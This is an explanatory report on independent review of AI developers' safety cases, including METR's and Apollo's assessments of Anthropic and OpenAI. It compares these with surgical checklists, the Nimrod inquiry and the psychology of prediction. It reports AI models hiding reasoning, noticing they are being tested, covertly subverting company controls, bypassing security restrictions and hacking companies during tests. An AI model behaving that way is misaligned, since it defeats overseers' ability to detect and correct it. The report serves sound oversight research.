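| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agreed | Anthropic didn't specify how complex the tasks had to be |
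| It is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | The tests might miss bad motives that the model doesn't spell out in its reasoning |

The objection about unspoken motives slightly reduced METR's confidence in the report. METR still thought such motives were unlikely and would not create a significant risk, given the model's limited abilities. It also wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which results would have changed the conclusion.

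An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. After Anthropic revised its report, METR's final review listed 9 minor issues and 3 significant ones. These revisions improved the report's argument but didn't make the models safer. METR's other recommendations, such as tracking incidents and running additional tests, could reduce the risk if Anthropic followed them.

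The review came out about five months after Anthropic released Opus 4, too late to affect the launch. METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, so its methods might not have worked against a developer that was trying to mislead it.

### METR's later reviews of Anthropic

METR also reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again after the model's release. This time it assessed two versions, the one from February 11, 2026, and a revision that Anthropic shared on March 3. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the revision. It published both reviews, so readers can compare its views before and after the changes.

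For the second version, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but in need of more analysis in some parts. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it was concerned that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests and that some misbehavior might have gone unnoticed.

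METR objected more broadly to the section on automated research in another Anthropic report from February. Anthropic had used surveys of its staff as evidence, but METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

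That possibility soon became more than theoretical. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions METR's November report about Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly. METR had identified a missing risk some months before it became a public concern. This is only one example, and faster research isn't an incident, but more examples like this would be good evidence that outside review works.

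METR's review of the February report applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR wrote the review, Anthropic had already given Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

### From testing models to examining companies

Outsiders have tested individual models more often than they have assessed a company's overall risk. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and laboratory planning, among other things.

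In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal misalignment tests on the other's models, with some safeguards turned off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that no model was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more worrying than comparable Claude models, especially in how readily they cooperated with misuse.

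According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that no single team can explore all the choices involved in designing these tests. A competitor has the skill to test a model well and a commercial reason to find faults in it, but it may be lenient if the model's developer is about to publish results on the competitor's own models. Anthropic's finding that o3 was better aligned than Opus 4 is more credible because it was unflattering to Anthropic. But people were already using all of these models, so the exchange could only help with later launches.

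Outsiders who test a model before launch may have very little time. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. The results can also be hard to interpret. In October 2026, Apollo found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but was much more likely to mention that it was being tested, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of sabotage ability, so those tests could no longer measure how capable it was.

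More time with the finished model would not help with failures during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the company as well as the model. For example, a company's monitors may not cover all of its internal use, or its staff may respond badly to a warning.

METR had already tried reviewing companies in this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate outside a company's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The assessment covered only one month, so METR would have to repeat it as the companies adopted new models and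 safeguards.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access." On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations.

| Organization | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
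| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Chooses its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |

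Apollo's assignment is the closest to testing a safety case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could disprove any of these claims; a single recorded attempt, for instance, would refute the third. But if Apollo finds no attempts, the reliability of its conclusion will depend on which records OpenAI lets it see.

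The assessors will see much more than the public does, including some unreleased models and training records, but Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

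OpenAI also restricts conversations with its staff. If an employee who isn't on a preapproved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These rules help keep rumors out of the reports, but employees with damaging information have the most reason to avoid a process that involves their employer.

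Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

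If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. These routes let it bypass an uncooperative manager, but OpenAI still makes the final decision.

OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest include disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Such work may still make training safer, but it's less useful to a public that wants an independent verdict.

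OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports, but under Apollo's agreement, an unfavorable finding isn't a sufficient reason for removal. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use.

A more serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a danger in an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, the board's committee would receive the full findings but the public would not.

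Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have not published results yet. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot's scope. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might not reach a definite finding.

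### What employees know

Employees may know about a problem that no document mentions or gives enough weight, as some testers did before the GPT-4o update. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

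OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It cited its delay in starting to train a recent model.

These accounts don't show how common the fears are, because worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. They also don't show that sign-offs are failing. If staff think a model is too dangerous to release and the company hasn't released it, the sign-off process may be working.

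That is less comforting if the company is already using the model. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies often haven't had much safety testing and may run without safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged cases of this. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

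A reviewer could get better evidence by asking randomly chosen employees, in confidence, whether they know of a serious problem that the risk report leaves out. The number who said yes would be more informative than the number who contacted a journalist. METR's doubts about staff surveys matter less here because it's easier to say whether you have seen a problem than to estimate how much AI speeds up your work. OpenAI's preapproved list would make such a survey difficult.

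### What counts as failing a review

METR's pilot review defined a failing result as a "critical" issue, one severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR found none. But the review tested whether Anthropic described the risk correctly, not whether the risk was acceptable. If Anthropic had called the risk high and METR had agreed, the report would have passed. Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much and what the company must do if the risk exceeds that limit.

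Reviewers may also hesitate to fail a developer whose cooperation they need for the next review. Nothing suggests that METR softened its conclusions for this reason. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

It's too early to judge these reviews by what happened afterward. Nobody has reported a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4 or 4.6, but catastrophes are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the reviews were right. If reviewers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the true figure was 1%, there would still be a 99% chance of no catastrophe in the first year.

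Reviewers could learn more by forecasting smaller events. For example, before a company gives staff a new agent, reviewers could predict how many times the agent will bypass a security restriction in the next six months, then compare the forecast with the company's records.

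## What medicine, aviation and psychology show about checklists and judgment

To learn whether a review works, researchers have to compare, across many cases, what reviewers checked with what happened afterward. AI developers don't have enough launches for this yet, but surgeons around the world were already performing an estimated 234 million operations a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) began testing a checklist for surgery.

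### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO's 19-item list in eight cities, including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team goes through the list aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and any allergies, and check whether they have given any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. They introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon, anesthesia staff and nurses each raise their concerns. At the end, they confirm that they have counted the needles and sponges.

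Most of these are procedural checks, which the team satisfies by carrying out a step, but the steps address known causes of harm. Earlier studies had found, for example, that giving antibiotics at the right time cut surgical-site infections by 33 to 88%.

Each hospital followed one group of patients before it introduced the checklist and another afterward, for totals of 3,733 and 3,955 patients. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The fall in deaths is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003).

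It is less clear how the checklist achieved this. The researchers tracked six of the safety steps, and teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% after. One hospital completed all six for about 94% of its patients in both periods, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Another never completed all six for any patient, and its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%.

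Better use of antibiotics is the obvious explanation for much of that second improvement. The share of patients needing antibiotics who received them correctly at that hospital rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The improvement at the hospital that already completed the steps is harder to explain. It may have come from the team briefings, which none of the eight hospitals had held formally before, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. The overall improvement remained significant when the researchers accounted for whether an observer was in the room, but staff without an observer still knew that someone was counting complications.

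### What happened when Ontario required it

In 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterward.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
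| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Use of the checklist | Six key steps completed for 56.7% of patients | Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. If the difference of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything close to halving deaths.

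One explanation for the disappointing result is that Ontario's hospitals ticked the boxes without changing what they did. The province did not require team training, and the hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought such figures were unlikely to be accurate, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. This does not prove that checklists work when people use them properly, because staff may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of bias probably explains much of the difference.

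The other explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. Its hospitals had offered local leaders and their administrators' support, and the study had no comparison group without the checklist. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish their results than those that don't. Ontario's figures include nearly every hospital in the province, so they are much less open to this bias.

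Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since about 61% of them had outpatient procedures. But lower risk can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not statistically significant either.

A commentary published by Longwoods in Canada objected to the study's methods and conclusions and warned that the study might do patients a disservice. One of the commentators had helped introduce the checklist in every province, so he knew the program well but also had a stake in its success.

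Urbach and colleagues subtitled a 2014 follow-up article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" They couldn't tell which from their data, because they had only the hospitals' own reports of how teams used the list. The Ontario study is the better guide to what happens when a government requires a checklist, but it can't show how much a well-run checklist would help.

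### What surgery suggests for AI launches

Checklists work best for steps that people know matter but sometimes leave out. AI developers have this problem too. Anthropic nearly underestimated Claude Mythos Preview because of oversights in its testing, and a list of settings to confirm before each test might have helped.

AI developers could also easily copy the requirement that everyone speak before the first incision. At a launch meeting, each team that worked with the model could state its biggest concern before anyone discusses test scores, and someone could write the concerns down. This would make testers' doubts more likely to reach the people who approve the model.

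Governments that ask AI companies to report whether they followed their own frameworks could run into the same problem as Ontario. Companies will probably report nearly perfect compliance, and governments will learn very little from the figure. It would be more useful to pick a few launches at random and have someone repeat part of the testing.

Surgical patients face many of the same dangers year after year, so a checklist based on past operations fits the next one fairly well. A checklist based on past AI models is less likely to fit the next model, because that model may be able to do something no earlier one could, and the people who misuse it will look for whatever the list leaves out.

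Researchers would also struggle to measure the benefit of an AI checklist. Suppose a sign-off process cuts the share of launches that lead to a serious incident from 10% to 4.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. That comes to about 376 launches with the process and 376 without it. Even a process that prevented half of all serious incidents could go unproven for many years.

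### How a safety case missed the danger on a Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and ignited on a hot air duct. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

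The aircraft had a safety case that should have revealed this. The defense company BAE Systems wrote most of it, a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books.

Haddon-Cave found failures at every stage. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, and gave its customer the impression it had finished the job. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully before signing off, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without reading any of the reports. Everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise.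 Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he added that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had played no part in the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed. He also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. A witness at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had made a similar complaint about the railways, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate.

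The Nimrod aircraft had an independent adviser and two sign-offs, but these didn't help because the people responsible hadn't read the material. AI companies could make the same mistake with outside reviewers. As a simple precaution, the first page of the launch document could state the number of unresolved hazards and name everyone who has read all the evidence. Employees who use the model every day should also help write the document, since they are best placed to notice what its writers have missed.

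AI developers sometimes clear a model partly because it is no more capable than a predecessor that caused no disaster, which resembles the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". The Nimrod had a far longer record than any AI model, but the air force had changed how it used the aircraft. The permanent refueling equipment dated from about 1989, and the fleet flew more intensively from the late 1990s. Similarly, a model's good record as a chatbot is weak evidence about what it will do as an agent with access to a company's servers.

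Diligence might not be enough for AI, though. Engineers already understood that fuel burns when it touches a very hot pipe, so a competent team could have found the Nimrod's hazard by examining the aircraft and its history. Nobody can yet examine an AI model that thoroughly, so a team that reads every page and resolves every listed hazard might still miss a serious hazard that nobody listed.

The inquiry also can't show how often safety cases fail, because hazards that engineers find and fix in time rarely lead to one.

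### Looking for reasons a system is unsafe

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming the system was safe. In December 2009 the British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009).

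In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposed making safety cases the basis of regulation in the United States, mainly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and can nearly always find some. Leveson therefore wants people to try to show that the system is unsafe.

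Leveson argued in a message titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* that people who review safety cases suffer from the same bias as those who write them, so hiring a reviewer may not correct it. Someone who reads 200 pages of reasons why a system is safe will tend to think about those reasons and may never consider a danger the document leaves out. A reviewer could reduce this effect by listing ways the system might cause harm before opening the safety case.

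Supporters of safety cases have accepted part of this criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that authors also try to understand why a system may be unsafe. Collecting defeaters serves the same purpose, but only if the people looking for them want to find them.

Leveson's criticism of safety cases applies to AI much better than her alternative does. She expects detailed rules based on past accidents to work better than asking regulators to judge each new argument. This makes sense for aircraft, because investigators have studied crashes for decades. AI has few well-documented accidents, and a rule that would have prevented the last one may not fit the next model.

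### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates." *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". A comparison between industries can't establish that safety cases cause accidents, since offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case. Regulators may also be more likely to demand safety cases in industries that have had disasters.

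The evidence for safety cases is thin too. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether the method improves safety. Most of that research consists of interviews, literature reviews, and accounts of individual projects that went well. All three work at the University of York, where researchers helped develop modern safety cases, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

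They explain that such research is difficult for any safety method, because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and no manager wants to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. They also doubt that a safety case ever has no effect, since it at least uses money that could have paid for other safety work. They find it more useful to ask whether safety cases do more good than the alternatives, and under what conditions.

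AI companies could answer part of this question with a simple experiment. A company could take a finished safety case, insert ten known errors, and give copies to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers. It would ask one group whether the system is safe and the other how the system could cause a disaster. If Leveson is right, the second group should find more of the errors. The company should also give both groups a sound case and count their false alarms, because reviewers who object to everything would find all ten errors without distinguishing sound cases from flawed ones. This would show which instructions make reviewers better at finding mistakes, though it wouldn't measure accidents.

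### Fixed rules and expert judgment

Psychologists have studied for decades whether experts do better with a checklist or by forming an overall view of all the evidence, and the results don't favor the overall view. That makes relying on experts' overall judgment a doubtful fix for checklists that can turn into box-ticking.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of making predictions from information about a person. In the "clinical" method, people weigh the evidence informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the "mechanical" method, they apply a fixed procedure to it, such as an equation. A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues pooled the results of 136 comparisons of the two methods. In most of them, the mechanical method predicted at least as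 well as the experts.

This is surprising because experts can consider details that a formula ignores. But they are inconsistent. Suppose a formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with what happens. An expert uses the same information and, on average, gives it the same weight, but is sometimes tired or swayed by the previous case. If the expert's judgments have a correlation of 0.8 with the formula's predictions and the differences are random, their correlation with the outcome is only 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The expert would have to know something useful that the formula leaves out to predict as well as the formula does.

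Launch decisions often rely on the clinical method, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Sol. Outside reviewers also discuss a lot of evidence and reach an overall judgment. Grove's findings are a good reason not to assume these judgments are better than a simple rule.

These findings do not justify trusting current launch checklists, however. A good formula is trustworthy because researchers have compared its predictions with real outcomes. OpenAI's provisional thresholds for Critical biology risk can be applied mechanically, but experts set them by judgment, and nobody has tested whether models above them cause more harm than models below them.

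### Can anyone write such a rule for AI?

A reliable rule needs many similar cases whose outcomes are known. A hospital can follow thousands of patients with the same illness, whereas a frontier AI developer might release about a dozen important models in a year, each with different abilities and safeguards. Even if 20 similar launches led to no serious incidents, the true incident rate could still be as high as 14% per launch, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in 20 launches.

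Acting on a rule also prevents the people who use it from seeing some outcomes. A parole board never learns how the prisoners it kept in prison would have behaved if released, and an AI company never learns what a model it withheld would have done after launch.

A lack of data weakens expert judgment as well as rules, because experts need feedback to learn. A doctor can learn from patients who get better or worse, but nobody has seen enough AI catastrophes to develop good intuition about which models will cause one. For the most severe risks, a company has neither a tested rule nor a tested expert, so leaving a wide margin of safety makes more sense than arguing about which to trust.

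Conditions for good judgment are much better with everyday misbehavior, which a company can count after release. For GPT-5.4, simply guessing no change was hard to beat, which would not surprise psychologists. A company should check whether its experts predict better than such a rule before letting them overrule it.

A rule can take people's impressions into account. Grove and Meehl count interviewers' ratings as information that a fixed procedure can combine, and a company could treat testers' unease the same way. For example, ten testers could try every update and record, before discussing it, whether it seems worse than the current version. If three or more thought so, the company would automatically delay the update and test it further. If OpenAI had used a rule like this for GPT-4o, its leaders would not have had to decide on the spot how much weight to give a vague feeling.

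Leaders could still overrule the procedure if they wrote down their reasons. It should be easy for them to delay a launch that the rule would allow and much harder to approve one that it would delay. After 50 updates, the company could count how often the testers' warnings, the rule and the leaders' exceptions had been right.
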